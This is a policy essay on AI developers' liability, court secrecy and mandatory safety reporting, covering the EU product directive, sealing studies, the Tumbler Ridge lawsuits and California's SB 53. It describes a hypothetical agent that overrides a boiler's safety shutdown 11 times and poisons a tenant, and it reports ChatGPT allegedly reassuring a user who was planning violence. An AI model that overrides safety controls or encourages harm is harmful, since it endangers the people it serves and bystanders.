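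A company usually knows better than a regulator what its product can do and what a safeguard would cost. A regulator who writes one rule for everybody will make it too strict for some companies and too lax for others, whereas the threat of damages lets each company decide on precautions using what it knows. AI developers know more than officials about their own models, but governments know more about some of the dangers. A developer can see that its model answers questions about nuclear weapons, but judging whether the answers would work may require people with security clearances. Reporting duties also give regulators some of the developers' knowledge, so any later safety rule would be better informed.

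*Ability to pay.* A company has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond what it could pay. If a hypothetical developer with $100 billion in assets runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $2 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $2 billion, but its expected payment is at most $100 million, or 5 percent of that. Nuclear power has the same problem. Kierans and colleagues note that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps American nuclear operators' liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry, which gets victims paid quickly but does nothing to limit the size of an accident. The United States also licenses and inspects reactors, so it has never relied on liability alone. This factor strongly favors regulation for AI catastrophes, but it matters much less for an injury to one user, which any large developer can afford.

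Companies also have too little reason to be careful if they can escape lawsuits because victims don't know who hurt them or find out too late. Victims could learn what happened from incident reports, which would make lawsuits more likely, but the three states keep these reports confidential. Data breach laws address a similar problem by requiring companies to notify the people affected. A similar duty to notify identifiable victims of AI incidents would link reporting to lawsuits more directly than another public summary would.

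Liability normally has lower administrative costs than regulation, because courts spend money only after something has gone wrong, while a regulator has to supervise every company, including the careful ones. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, so supervising all of them is fairly cheap, and a single lawsuit against one of them can involve millions of pages of documents.

Together, these factors favor lawsuits for ordinary injuries with an identifiable cause and rules set in advance for catastrophes. One model can cause both kinds of harm, so its developer would face both lawsuits and rules. In a 1983 working paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell concluded more broadly that using both methods is generally better than using either alone, because regulators know too little and some injurers escape paying.

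### Why a modest rule can make liability work better

Shavell's argument for using both depends on some companies escaping a suit or going bankrupt. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found a reason that applies even if every victim sues and every company can pay: a company that might face a negligence claim does not know in advance how much care a court will require.

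In the model, a company chooses a level of precaution *x*, which costs *C(x)* and leaves an expected accident cost of *A(x)*. The best level for society minimizes *C(x) + A(x)*. The company pays for an accident only if the court later decides that *x* was too low, which happens with probability *R(x)*, so the company chooses *x* to minimize *C(x) + A(x)R(x)*.

Uncertainty about what courts will demand has two opposite effects on how much care the company takes. Extra care prevents harm that the company might not have had to pay for, which weakens its incentive, but it also makes a court less likely to find the company negligent, which strengthens the incentive. When the company has only a vague idea of the standard, a little more care hardly changes its chance of losing, so the first effect outweighs the second and the company takes too little care. When it knows the standard almost exactly,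 it takes slightly too much care, to be safe.

Under a minimum safety rule, a company can no longer hope that a court will accept less than the minimum. The table shows an invented example in which a developer can spend $10 million, $20 million or $30 million on safety. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Safety spending | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Chance of liability, no rule | Developer's expected cost, no rule | Chance of liability, $10 million minimum | Developer's expected cost, $10 million minimum |
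|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 70 | 50% | 40.0 | 100% | 70.0 |
| 20 | 46 | 66 | 45% | 40.7 | 90% | 61.4 |
| 30 | 42 | 72 | 40% | 46.8 | 80% | 63.6 |

Society is best off if the developer spends $20 million. With liability alone, the developer spends $10 million, because that costs it slightly less overall. If the law also requires it to spend at least $10 million, it spends $20 million, because it still fears a lawsuit. Kolstad and colleagues proved that when it is best to combine liability with a legal minimum, the best minimum is generally below the ideal level of care.

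The result assumes that courts will treat the minimum as too little. In the example, a developer that spends exactly $10 million is certain to lose in court. Real courts are less predictable, although Kolstad and colleagues noted that none accepted compliance with a regulation as a complete defense to negligence. If a liability shield guaranteed immunity to a developer that spent $10 million, lawsuits would give it no reason to spend more.

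Later work has supported using regulation and liability together. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) completed the argument in a comment with the same title, using one mild extra assumption. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* finds another reason to use both. Money cannot fully compensate for death or serious injury, so negligence law alone works poorly if potential victims can affect their own exposure to the danger.

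It seems hard to predict how careful courts will require frontier AI developers to be, because they have decided hardly any cases on the question. Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering as their example of a new technology with this problem, but their model concerns rules that set a minimum level of safety. Under the American state laws, a developer largely chooses its own minimum. The economic argument therefore supports combining lawsuits with safety standards more clearly than combining them with transparency requirements.

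### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

Europe has the most developed legal link between a company's records and its liability. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. A May 2026 correction changed that date from December 9. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law. A 1985 directive still covers older products.

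The new directive explicitly treats software as a product. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to prove only the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Damage includes death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and the loss of private property or data. Only natural persons have a right to compensation, so a hacked company would have to sue on a different legal basis.

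In a hypothetical case, an AI agent manages household appliances for a tenant in Lyon. One night in February 2027, the gas boiler detects a fault and locks itself off. To keep the apartment warm, the agent restarts it 11 times, and the tenant suffers carbon monoxide poisoning. The app's history shows the restarts, and a heating engineer writes that they probably caused exhaust gas to leak.

That probably makes the claim plausible enough for the tenant to demand evidence. The court must then require the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The tenant could ask for tests of how the agent responds to safety shutdowns, logs from that night and complaints about similar cases. The judge can protect trade secrets, and can also order the company to present the material in a form that is easy to understand, which would help if the relevant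 details are spread across several gigabytes of logs. If the agent runs on another company's model and a defect in that model made the agent defective, the model's developer can also be liable for the whole damage.

The company now has a strong reason to disclose the evidence, because if it doesn't, the court presumes that the agent was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the agent broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once the tenant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the poisoning if such a defect typically causes that kind of damage.

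The tenant may still be unable to prove the claim if the company hands over everything but nobody can explain why the model ignored the shutdown. The court must then presume a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the tenant shows that the missing element is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that a blocked chimney would have poisoned the tenant even without the restarts.

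Reporting rules could matter most for the presumption about mandatory safety requirements, because a published audit or incident report might show a violation that the tenant could never have found. But the presumption applies only if the requirement was meant to protect against the kind of damage that occurred. The AI Act's duties for the most capable models concern systemic risk, and a judge may not think they were meant to prevent one poisoning in Lyon. The tenant would probably do better relying on ordinary product safety rules.

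Published reports could also defeat one of the company's defenses. In most cases a manufacturer escapes liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect. This test is objective, so a rival's report of the same failure would count against the company even if its own staff had never noticed the problem.

The directive requires a company to disclose only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A developer that never tested how its agent handles shutdowns therefore has no test results to hand over, and a court may be unable to punish it for withholding them. Reporting laws could fill this gap by requiring developers to run and record such tests.

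The public benefits less than the tenant because the evidence goes to the other side in the lawsuit, and the directive does not require its publication. Member states must, however, publish final judgments from appeal courts and the highest courts, and the European Commission must put them in a public database. For these claims, European law also prevents contracts and national laws from limiting the company's liability to the injured person. A member state therefore could not offer immunity in return for safety reports, as supporters of liability shields want.

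### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have added

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and abandoned it in early 2025. It would have made fault-based lawsuits under national law easier, including some that the product directive does not cover. For example, if a hiring system rejects a job applicant because of her ethnicity, she cannot sue under the product directive because she was not injured and lost no property.

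The proposal would have let a person seek evidence before deciding to sue. If the system was high-risk under the AI Act, she would first have asked the company for its records. If the company refused and her suspicion was plausible, a court could have ordered it to preserve and disclose the necessary evidence. Under the product directive, by contrast, the duty to disclose begins only once a person is claiming compensation in court.

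If a company disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. Under certain conditions the court would also have presumed that this breach had caused the system's output or its failure to produce one. The applicant would still have had to show that the output or failure had caused her loss.

These rules would have been less useful for frontier models than for hiring software. Kierans and colleagues explain that the AI Act mostly defines high-risk systems by their intended use and treats powerful general-purpose models as a separate category. The right to early disclosure would therefore often not have covered a general chatbot.

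### Sealing, archives and missing records

One proposal would help the public, and not just the plaintiff, benefit from a lawsuit by limiting secrecy when safety is at stake. Since 1990, Florida has barred courts from entering orders that conceal a public hazard, meaning roughly something that has caused injury and is likely to do so again. A Texas rule from the same year goes further in one respect, because its presumption of openness can cover discovery material that nobody has filed with the court, if the material concerns a probable danger to public health or safety. Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed a federal Sunshine in Litigation Act, which would require judges to weigh public safety before approving secrecy, but it has not become law.

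An AI version of these rules would need an exception. A document about a brake defect helps drivers, whereas a document explaining how to bypass a model's protections against biological weapons also helps attackers. A court could release the date of the discovery, the failure rate and the company's response while sealing the method. Florida's definition also requires a past injury, so copying it would leave out near misses. (How often judges seal safety evidence is a separate, empirical matter.)

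Archives make evidence easier to find after a court has released it. Governments negotiated the settlements that produced the tobacco archive, and states have since repeated the approach. In 2021 the consulting firm McKinsey settled with nearly every state over its work for opioid manufacturers and agreed to release documents, which went to an archive run by Johns Hopkins University and the University of California, San Francisco. Attorneys general could demand similar terms from AI developers.

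A legislature could also put defendants who fail to keep required records at a disadvantage in court. American labor law has worked this way since *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946). If an employer has not kept proper records of working hours, employees can prove their unpaid work by reasonable inference, and the employer must then produce evidence to rebut that inference. In *Public Health Trust v. Valcin* (1987), Florida's Supreme Court approved a similar rule for hospitals. If a patient cannot prove their case because a required surgical record is missing or inadequate, the hospital may have to prove that it was not negligent.

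Under such a rule for AI, courts could presume that a danger was foreseeable if the developer released a model without the required risk assessment or lost the test records. The developer could rebut the presumption with other evidence. California requires developers to keep unredacted documents for five years, but violating that requirement creates no such presumption, so an injured person gains little from a violation. The presumption would also give companies a reason to keep records even when they fear what the records might show.

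### The Senate's draft duty of care

In September 2026, Senate negotiators discussed combining a duty of care with federal oversight. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. Three days later, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the commerce secretary could also demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test the products.

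This would allow lawsuits before anyone had been harmed. If the government blocked a model and the company sued, a judge would have to examine the evidence about the model's dangers before it was released. Some of that evidence might be public, although material about weapons would almost certainly stay sealed.

It is less clear whether injured people could sue under the duty of care. Negotiators had published no text, as Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, and Rozen could not determine what would count as "reasonable". The plan would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, such as help with nuclear or biological weapons. The wording of that clause could matter more than the duty itself. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on differing state "requirements" for medical devices also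 blocked many injury suits under state law. A bill meant to add federal oversight could therefore accidentally block injury suits unless it expressly preserved them.

Talks on AI safety between Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had stalled by the end of September, and no committee would act before the election, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. President Trump had suggested that existing powers were enough. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released her own principles, which included a role for federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). She had earlier called for scientists at the national laboratories to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or weapons. EconoTimes reported that Democrats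 planned bills on testing and liability, but these could still leave the two subjects unconnected if Congress passes them separately.

### Double costs and conflicting duties

Companies object that they would have to hire auditors, write reports and answer regulators, and then also pay lawyers to defend the same decisions in court. They might also face contradictory demands if an agency approved a safeguard and a jury later found the developer negligent for relying on it.

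The economic research partly supports this objection. Kolstad and colleagues found that adding a rule makes matters worse if fear of lawsuits already leads companies to take too much care. Developers could become too cautious if courts settle on clear standards for chatbots, or if extra precautions are cheap. A company might then delay a useful medical tool for months to avoid a small risk. The Kolstad model also leaves out the cost of running courts and agencies, so it cannot show that the benefits of combining rules and lawsuits would exceed the expense.

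Supporters can answer that much of the work overlaps, because auditors read largely the same test results, approval records and incident logs that lawyers later request. A company that keeps these records in order spends less time searching for them. Kierans and colleagues point to aviation, where software standards require developers to document their work throughout a program's life. They argue that this has helped innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability. Their evidence is case studies, and they do not measure the cost of the documentation. The expense would also fall mainly on large companies if Congress used a revenue threshold like the states' $500 million.

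The research also suggests reducing the burden by setting the required minimum lower than it would be without lawsuits. An agency could require a few essential tests and leave courts to decide whether a particular developer should have done more. This costs less than detailed rules for every product, but it leaves developers less certain about what will satisfy a court.

Many apparent conflicts between regulators and courts disappear if the rule only sets a minimum. If an agency requires two tests and a jury expected four, the developer could have satisfied both by running four. A real conflict arises if the law forbids what a court would demand. For example, regulators might order a developer to remove a warning that names a dangerous chemical reaction, because the warning could help someone build a weapon, and a user might then be injured because the warning was missing. The EU directive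 would excuse a manufacturer that proves the defect resulted from compliance with legal requirements. A company that did only the minimum when it was free to do more could not use this defense.

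## How much of what lawsuits uncover becomes public

Discovery informs the two sides of a lawsuit, but the public learns only what protective orders, sealing and settlements don't keep confidential, and the two sides often agree to all three. If only the plaintiffs' lawyers see developers' files, a lawsuit can compensate the injured while users, regulators and researchers learn nothing from it. The tobacco archive was an exception, and Minnesota had to negotiate to make it public.

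### Protective orders by agreement

Federal judges may issue a protective order for "good cause", for example to spare a party embarrassment or undue expense. The two sides often write the order together and ask the judge to sign it. Plaintiffs' lawyers agree because they want the documents quickly, and without an order the company would probably fight over each request. Under a blanket order, which is a common type, each side marks its own documents as confidential, and the marking stands unless the other side challenges it.

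In *Secrecy by Stipulation*, Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues (2024) measured how often judges approve these joint requests. They used machine learning to search the dockets (lists of filings and rulings) of more than 2.2 million federal civil cases from 2005 to 2014. Even with partial refusals counted as denials, judges granted about 96 percent of the requests. Of the 727 judges who had ruled on at least 25 joint requests, 392 never refused one. The researchers also read 300 of the granted orders. Of these, 68 percent did not mention good cause, and 83 percent contained no assessment of why the particular parties needed secrecy.

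A high approval rate doesn't prove that judges are careless, since lawyers may ask only for what they expect to get. They might also work out the wording informally with the judge's staff. If so, cases with two requests and one ruling should have few refusals, because the second request would be the corrected version. But the refusal rate in those cases was 7.7 percent, higher than average.

Two federal appeals courts also allow judges to sign a secrecy order the parties have agreed to, and require a finding of good cause only if somebody later challenges the secrecy. One is the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, where OpenAI and several of its competitors are based.

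Most lawsuits never have an agreed protective order, partly because many end before discovery. Parties requested one in 2.8 percent of all the civil cases, but in 8.5 percent of the cases filed in 2012 where the defendant had answered the complaint. The rate for AI cases is probably higher, because their evidence includes trade secrets and users' private conversations.

### The General Motors ignition switch

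Brooke Melton, a 29-year-old nurse, died after her Chevrolet Cobalt stalled on a highway in Georgia. Her parents sued General Motors, and their side discovered that the car's ignition switch was defective. Some people at the company had long known about the defect, and GM had quietly put a different switch in newer Cobalts.

The parents wanted to warn other drivers, but a December 2011 protective order, which their own side had agreed to, prevented them. According to Engstrom and colleagues, the state judge who issued the order reasoned that regulating GM was not the role of litigation.

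GM recalled about 2.6 million vehicles over the switch in 2014, and the defect was implicated in 124 deaths and 275 injuries. Those figures include crashes from before the protective order, so nobody can say how many people died because of the secrecy. Kevin Vincent, a former chief counsel of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, said the agency could have acted sooner if it had had the Meltons' evidence. The order didn't stop GM from telling the agency about the defect itself, and federal law required carmakers to report safety defects promptly. GM didn't meet that duty, and when the Meltons' lawsuit uncovered the defect, the order kept the evidence from people who could have used it.

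The families suing OpenAI in San Francisco can share discovery with each other because their cases are coordinated, which the Meltons could not do. But people who still use the product would not see that discovery.

### Sealed court records

A document is harder to keep secret once a lawyer attaches it to a motion, because it normally becomes a court record, which the public has a right to inspect. In most federal courts, a party that wants a record sealed must show compelling reasons, and the judge must explain the decision and seal no more than necessary. Trade secrets, medical records, national security and children's privacy can justify sealing, but harm to a company's reputation generally can't.

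In 2019, Reuters journalists used machine learning and manual review to analyze about 90 million docket entries from some 3.2 million federal civil cases. They found that judges had allowed sealing in at least 65 percent of product liability cases. They then examined the 115 largest groups of product cases that federal courts had consolidated over 20 years. In 55 of these groups, parties had filed information relevant to public health and safety under seal, according to Claims Journal (2019). Reuters' *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids* (2019) reports that the 115 groups contained nearly 250,000 individual lawsuits. In nearly a third of the groups, the parties had filed crucial motions entirely under seal.

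Reuters also found that hundreds of thousands of people were killed or seriously injured after judges let parties seal evidence about the products involved. This doesn't show how many of them would have avoided harm if the evidence had been public. Some patients would still have taken an opioid that their doctor prescribed.

Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues (2026), in *[Sealed Document]*, searched the dockets of more than 2 million federal civil cases of all kinds filed from 2005 to 2011, following each for three years. About 3 percent had at least one sealed document, rising to 10 percent among cases that reached summary judgment, the stage at which a judge may decide a case without a trial. These rates are far below the one Reuters found. Product cases depend heavily on company files, while many other suits end before anyone files much evidence, but that may not explain the whole gap.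 Suits against AI developers are more like the product cases.

Judges granted about 90 percent of the requests to seal. When the researchers read more than 600 orders themselves, they estimated that 96 percent granted the request in full. They suspect that their software mistook some refusals of other motions for refusals to seal. The draft gives the share of experienced judges who never refused a request as 12 percent in one place and 15 percent in another.

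The other side seldom opposes requests to seal filings. It contested about 7 percent, expressly agreed to 18 percent, and didn't respond to most of the rest. Only about half of the orders cited any legal standard, most often good cause, the easier test for protective orders. About 3 percent contained specific factual findings. More than half sealed entire filings, although redaction is the legally preferred option.

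The researchers acknowledge that lawyers might file only strong requests, which would explain a high approval rate. They base their criticism on the missing explanations instead. Their data end in 2014, but the practice evidently remains common. A recent count found motions to seal in more than 30,000 federal cases over five years, according to a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025).

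A court can later unseal a record if an outsider asks. In 2000 a Remington rifle killed nine-year-old Gus Barber in Montana when his mother released the safety to unload it. A federal court in the state had sealed the file of an earlier suit over an injury to another boy by the same model. The file contained evidence that Remington had known of the defect. In 2012 the court partly granted the Barbers' motion to unseal it. Outsiders rarely intervene, however. Law professor Elizabeth Rowe found that third parties intervened to oppose sealing in fewer than 0.3 percent of federal cases in the latest year of her data.

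### Why both sides may want a secret settlement

A company will pay to keep a lawsuit's outcome secret if other injured people might sue. Daughety and Reinganum (2002), in *Informational externalities in settlement bargaining*, modeled a company that has harmed more than one person. The first lawsuit alerts other victims, and its outcome can help them judge how likely the company is to be at fault. The first plaintiff can therefore demand money for keeping the outcome secret.

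Suppose the first plaintiff to sue a company has a claim worth $2 million, and 40 other people have similar injuries. If the settlement is public, 30 of them sue and the company pays each $1 million. If it is secret, only 6 sue. Secrecy saves the company $24 million, so it can offer the first plaintiff $5 million instead of $2 million and still save $21 million. Both parties to the settlement gain, while the 24 people who would have sued if it were public each lose $1 million.

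In *Secrecy and Safety* (2005), Daughety and Reinganum showed that secret settlements can make products more dangerous. Suppose, for example, that a company could prevent all injuries from its product with a $15 million redesign. It would make the redesign if it expected to settle publicly and face $32 million in payments, but not if it expected to settle secretly and face only $11 million.

Customers may buy less from companies that settle secretly. A company that commits to openness pays more in damages and research but keeps those sales, so it may prefer openness if an outside audit can verify its commitment cheaply enough. An AI developer could make this commitment and let an auditor read its settlement agreements. But the market pressure depends on customers understanding the danger, and AI can also injure people who were never customers, such as victims of a cyberattack by an AI agent,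 who have no purchases to withhold from its developer.

The best evidence on whether banning secrecy discourages settlements or reduces payments to plaintiffs comes from a different kind of case. California's STAND Act of 2018 restricts secret settlements of claims of sexual harassment, discrimination and abuse. *Shedding Light on Secret Settlements* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2025) examines the law's effects using 262,000 case filings from Los Angeles County. Filings fell slightly, and lawsuits did not become longer or more intense, according to the Rhode Center, the Stanford research center behind the study. Cases continued to settle. Employment lawyers told the researchers that payments did not seem to have fallen, though the researchers treat that finding as tentative.

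The result is encouraging for supporters of a similar rule for AI. But an employer accused of harassment may be protecting its reputation, while a developer with a defective model could be trying to avoid thousands of claims. The developer would pay more for silence, so a ban on secret settlements could cost the first plaintiff more than the STAND Act seems to have cost harassment victims.

### The Tumbler Ridge chat logs

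In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not alerted the police, and the shooter opened another account. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government sued OpenAI in California for negligence. OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the federal court to keep the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT sealed.

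In a December 3 ruling, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley required OpenAI to give specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the history of public access to court records and the policies favoring disclosure, The Canadian Press reported. She found a blanket request "particularly inappropriate" because the media had already published many of the conversations. The magazine *Mother Jones* had described some of them in September and November, relying partly on unnamed sources.

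OpenAI made three further arguments. It pointed to a continuing investigation by the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but the police had not asked for secrecy. It also mentioned British Columbia's privacy law. The judge called this reference vague and noted that, in more than a month, nobody in the province had asserted a privacy interest, while the provincial government opposed sealing. Finally, OpenAI cited the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications. The judge held that the company had not shown the act applies to ChatGPT.

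The judge did grant the plaintiffs' request to redact advice on making explosives or other weapons. The parties have 14 days to meet and work out a narrow proposal for filing those passages under seal. The judge refused the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. The shooter had told ChatGPT that she was a minor with mental health problems, and how the chatbot responded to her is a central issue in the case.

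The court released the documents on December 8. *'Barbie with a body count'* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the unredacted complaints describe a spring 2025 conversation in which the shooter wrote about thinking of a mass casualty attack. ChatGPT allegedly replied that violent thoughts without intention to act were more common than people realized. After the shooter mentioned having access to guns, it allegedly told her that the danger was "not hypothetical". In an exchange about attacking a shopping mall, it said it would not call the police.

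The logs are direct safety information because they show how a model's safeguards performed in conversations with a user who later killed people. The state reporting laws would not have required OpenAI to publish them, because the shooting fell below the laws' threshold for a catastrophe. But the plaintiffs chose which passages to quote in their complaints, and OpenAI may argue that other passages give a different impression. The logs also cannot show how OpenAI's staff decided not to call the police. Evidence of that decision would be in internal messages and testimony, which the ruling did not address.

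The ruling is also a poor guide to cases that attract less attention. OpenAI lost under the ordinary legal test once somebody made the judge apply it. The plaintiffs and a government both wanted the logs opened, and reporters were following the dispute. In the cases that Engstrom and colleagues studied, most requests to seal met no opposition.

### Settlements and deleted logs

Much less became public from the suits against Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Megan Garcia's claims over the death of her 14-year-old son go forward, but the following January Character.AI and Google settled that case and several others on secret terms.

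The public can still read the complaints, the ruling and the conversations that the families quoted. But the first major chatbot cases to survive a motion to dismiss ended without a public account of what the developer knew about teenagers' use of its chatbots. At a trial, employees would have had to explain this under questioning. If the families' lawyers obtained internal records before the settlement, any protective order would normally still bind them. The families had good reasons to settle, including avoiding years of litigation about their children.

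Evidence can also be deleted or hidden before anyone asks a judge to seal it. The news organizations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in New York have accused it of deleting ChatGPT conversation logs. They also say it concealed for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for the plaintiffs' content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They have asked the judge to impose sanctions. These remain accusations, and they are separate from the earlier dispute over lawyers' messages about deleted training data.

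In May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises to users. Its duty to keep new conversations under the order ended that September. Deleting conversations on schedule protects users from leaks and subpoenas, but it also destroys the best record of how a company's safeguards perform, and a court cannot later unseal that record. The copyright plaintiffs want the logs to find copied articles. A family in an injury case might need the same kind of log to show that a safeguard failed repeatedly.

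### Privacy as a reason for secrecy

People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and crimes, and few expect a stranger's lawyer to read what they wrote. Lee (2026), in *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private*, warns that these conversations are company records that courts can order preserved, produced and used as evidence. If users fear this, some may stop asking for help they need.

The users whose chats appear in a large set of logs are not parties to the case and usually don't know that their chats are part of it. Removing their names may not be enough to protect them, because a woman's neighbors can recognize her from her job, her town and her rare illness. The logs also contain details about people she mentions, who never used the chatbot. Keeping such logs secret in discovery seems right, and the New York court's approach of removing identifying details and letting only lawyers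 see them is a reasonable compromise.

The argument is weaker for the logs at the center of an injury case. In the Raine case, the parents chose to publish their son's conversations. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, the judge gave weight to the fact that no person or public body in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest. But someone the shooter mentioned in passing might not have asserted one because they didn't know the logs named them. A judge could check for such people and redact their names without sealing the rest.

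Most safety information, such as a table of failure rates, a message about a release date or a decision to raise a risk threshold, has little to do with users' privacy because it usually contains no user's personal data. Developers who want it sealed would have to cite trade secrets or security. Those reasons can be valid, as they were for the redactions on explosives, but they apply to particular passages.

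### What would show how much stays hidden

Nobody has counted how much evidence about AI remains secret. Researchers could start by repeating the Reuters review for every suit against a large AI developer, recording the protective order, each request to seal, whether anyone opposed it and how the judge ruled. Federal dockets contain most of this information, but many of the suits against OpenAI are in state court, so researchers would have to collect those records separately.

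Dockets do not show how many documents a company handed over or how many it marked confidential. Judges could require each side to file those two numbers when a case ends. If a developer produced 400,000 documents, marked 390,000 confidential and 600 ever appeared in the public record, readers would know how much was kept secret but not how important it was, because most of the hidden documents might be routine items such as calendar invitations.

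Judging how much the confidential documents matter requires reading them. A court could appoint a neutral expert to examine a random sample and report, without quoting them, what share contained test results, known failures or staff warnings that the public had not seen. The expert could also compare those facts with the developer's transparency reports. A high share would mean that the reports leave out a great deal and that court secrecy keeps it hidden. If the expert found little, secrecy would be hiding less of what lawsuits uncover than critics suppose.

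Settlements are the hardest part to measure. The Rhode Center (2026) notes that researchers don't know how many claims end with nondisclosure agreements, or what those agreements typically say. A legislature could require developers to file the confidentiality clauses of their settlements with a regulator, with names and amounts removed. Researchers could then see whether developers were keeping the facts of an injury confidential or only the amount paid.

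## Whether required reports are complete and true

Court secrecy would matter less if the public could learn what it needs to know from developers' own reports. For that, the law must require developers to cover the dangers that matter, and someone must be able to catch a company that omits or invents test results. California's law has been in force since January 2026, long enough to reveal weaknesses on both points. Older reporting rules for factories and cars suggest which of these weaknesses lawmakers can fix.

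### Who reads mandatory disclosures

Law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandated disclosure is among the most common forms of regulation and among the least successful. For example, a lawmaker who sees people signing bad mortgages orders lenders to tell them more. The order costs the state almost nothing, and few people oppose it. But it helps only if borrowers notice the document, read it, understand it and choose better because of it, and most don't get past the first steps. Every new document also competes for attention with all the others. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that a legislature that has required disclosure can feel it has dealt with a problem and never pass a stronger rule.

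Their main target is information meant to help ordinary people make unfamiliar and complicated choices. Few ChatGPT users will open a framework on catastrophic risk, but journalists, researchers, rival companies and officials can read it for them. This has worked for pollution. American factories have had to report their toxic releases to a public inventory since the late 1980s. In *Pollution as News* (1995), James Hamilton found that journalists were more likely to write about companies that reported higher releases. Companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the government first released the data.

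But expert readers can't ensure that companies report true figures. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton (2006) later compared the factories' reports with readings from government air monitors. For lead and nitric acid, companies had reported large reductions that the monitors did not detect. This comparison was possible only because the government had its own instruments, whereas the developer of a frontier model owns nearly all the instruments for measuring it.

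The political objection is partly right about California. Senator Wiener's first bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut a model down, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. SB 53 requires neither. But Newsom might not have signed a stronger bill, and Illinois has since added an audit requirement to much the same text, so a disclosure law can also be a first step toward stronger rules.

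### California's first year

Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. OpenAI published its own, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. It covers the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its headings use the terms of the EU's code of practice, so OpenAI apparently wrote one document for both jurisdictions.

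The first public accusation of a violation came in February. OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as a high cybersecurity risk under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, argued that this rating required OpenAI to add safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, and that OpenAI had not done so. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods, and that it believed this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". A developer that writes its own rules is also the first to interpret them, and violations are hard to establish when the rules are vague.

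In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of at least three more violations. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, explains that OpenAI had promised in its May framework to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in every category. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them. OpenAI had instead evaluated the models under its older Preparedness Framework and given Astra that policy's highest rating for cyber risk, but the policy does not include an assessment of loss of control. OpenAI said that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53 and that the May framework explains how its existing practices fit particular regulations.

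The September accusation looks stronger than the February one on the facts Forlini reports. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework and to summarize the assessments that it makes under that framework. OpenAI could argue that it assigned the tiers privately and that its system cards (the long safety documents it releases with its models) summarize enough. Readers would still have no summary of the loss of control assessment.

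The Midas Project needed no inside information for either accusation because it could compare public documents. Outsiders can also catch a developer that breaks a numerical promise. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives an example from August 2025, before the law applied. xAI had promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a public test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Anyone who doubted the score could have rerun the test, since both the test and the model were available. Outsiders can't rerun a biological weapons test that has secret questions and uses a version of the model without its safeguards, and comparing documents would not expose a false score.

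State officials do not seem to know much more. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said at a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", Mission Local reported. California's first anonymized overview of incident reports is not due until 2027, so the public cannot tell whether developers have filed any.

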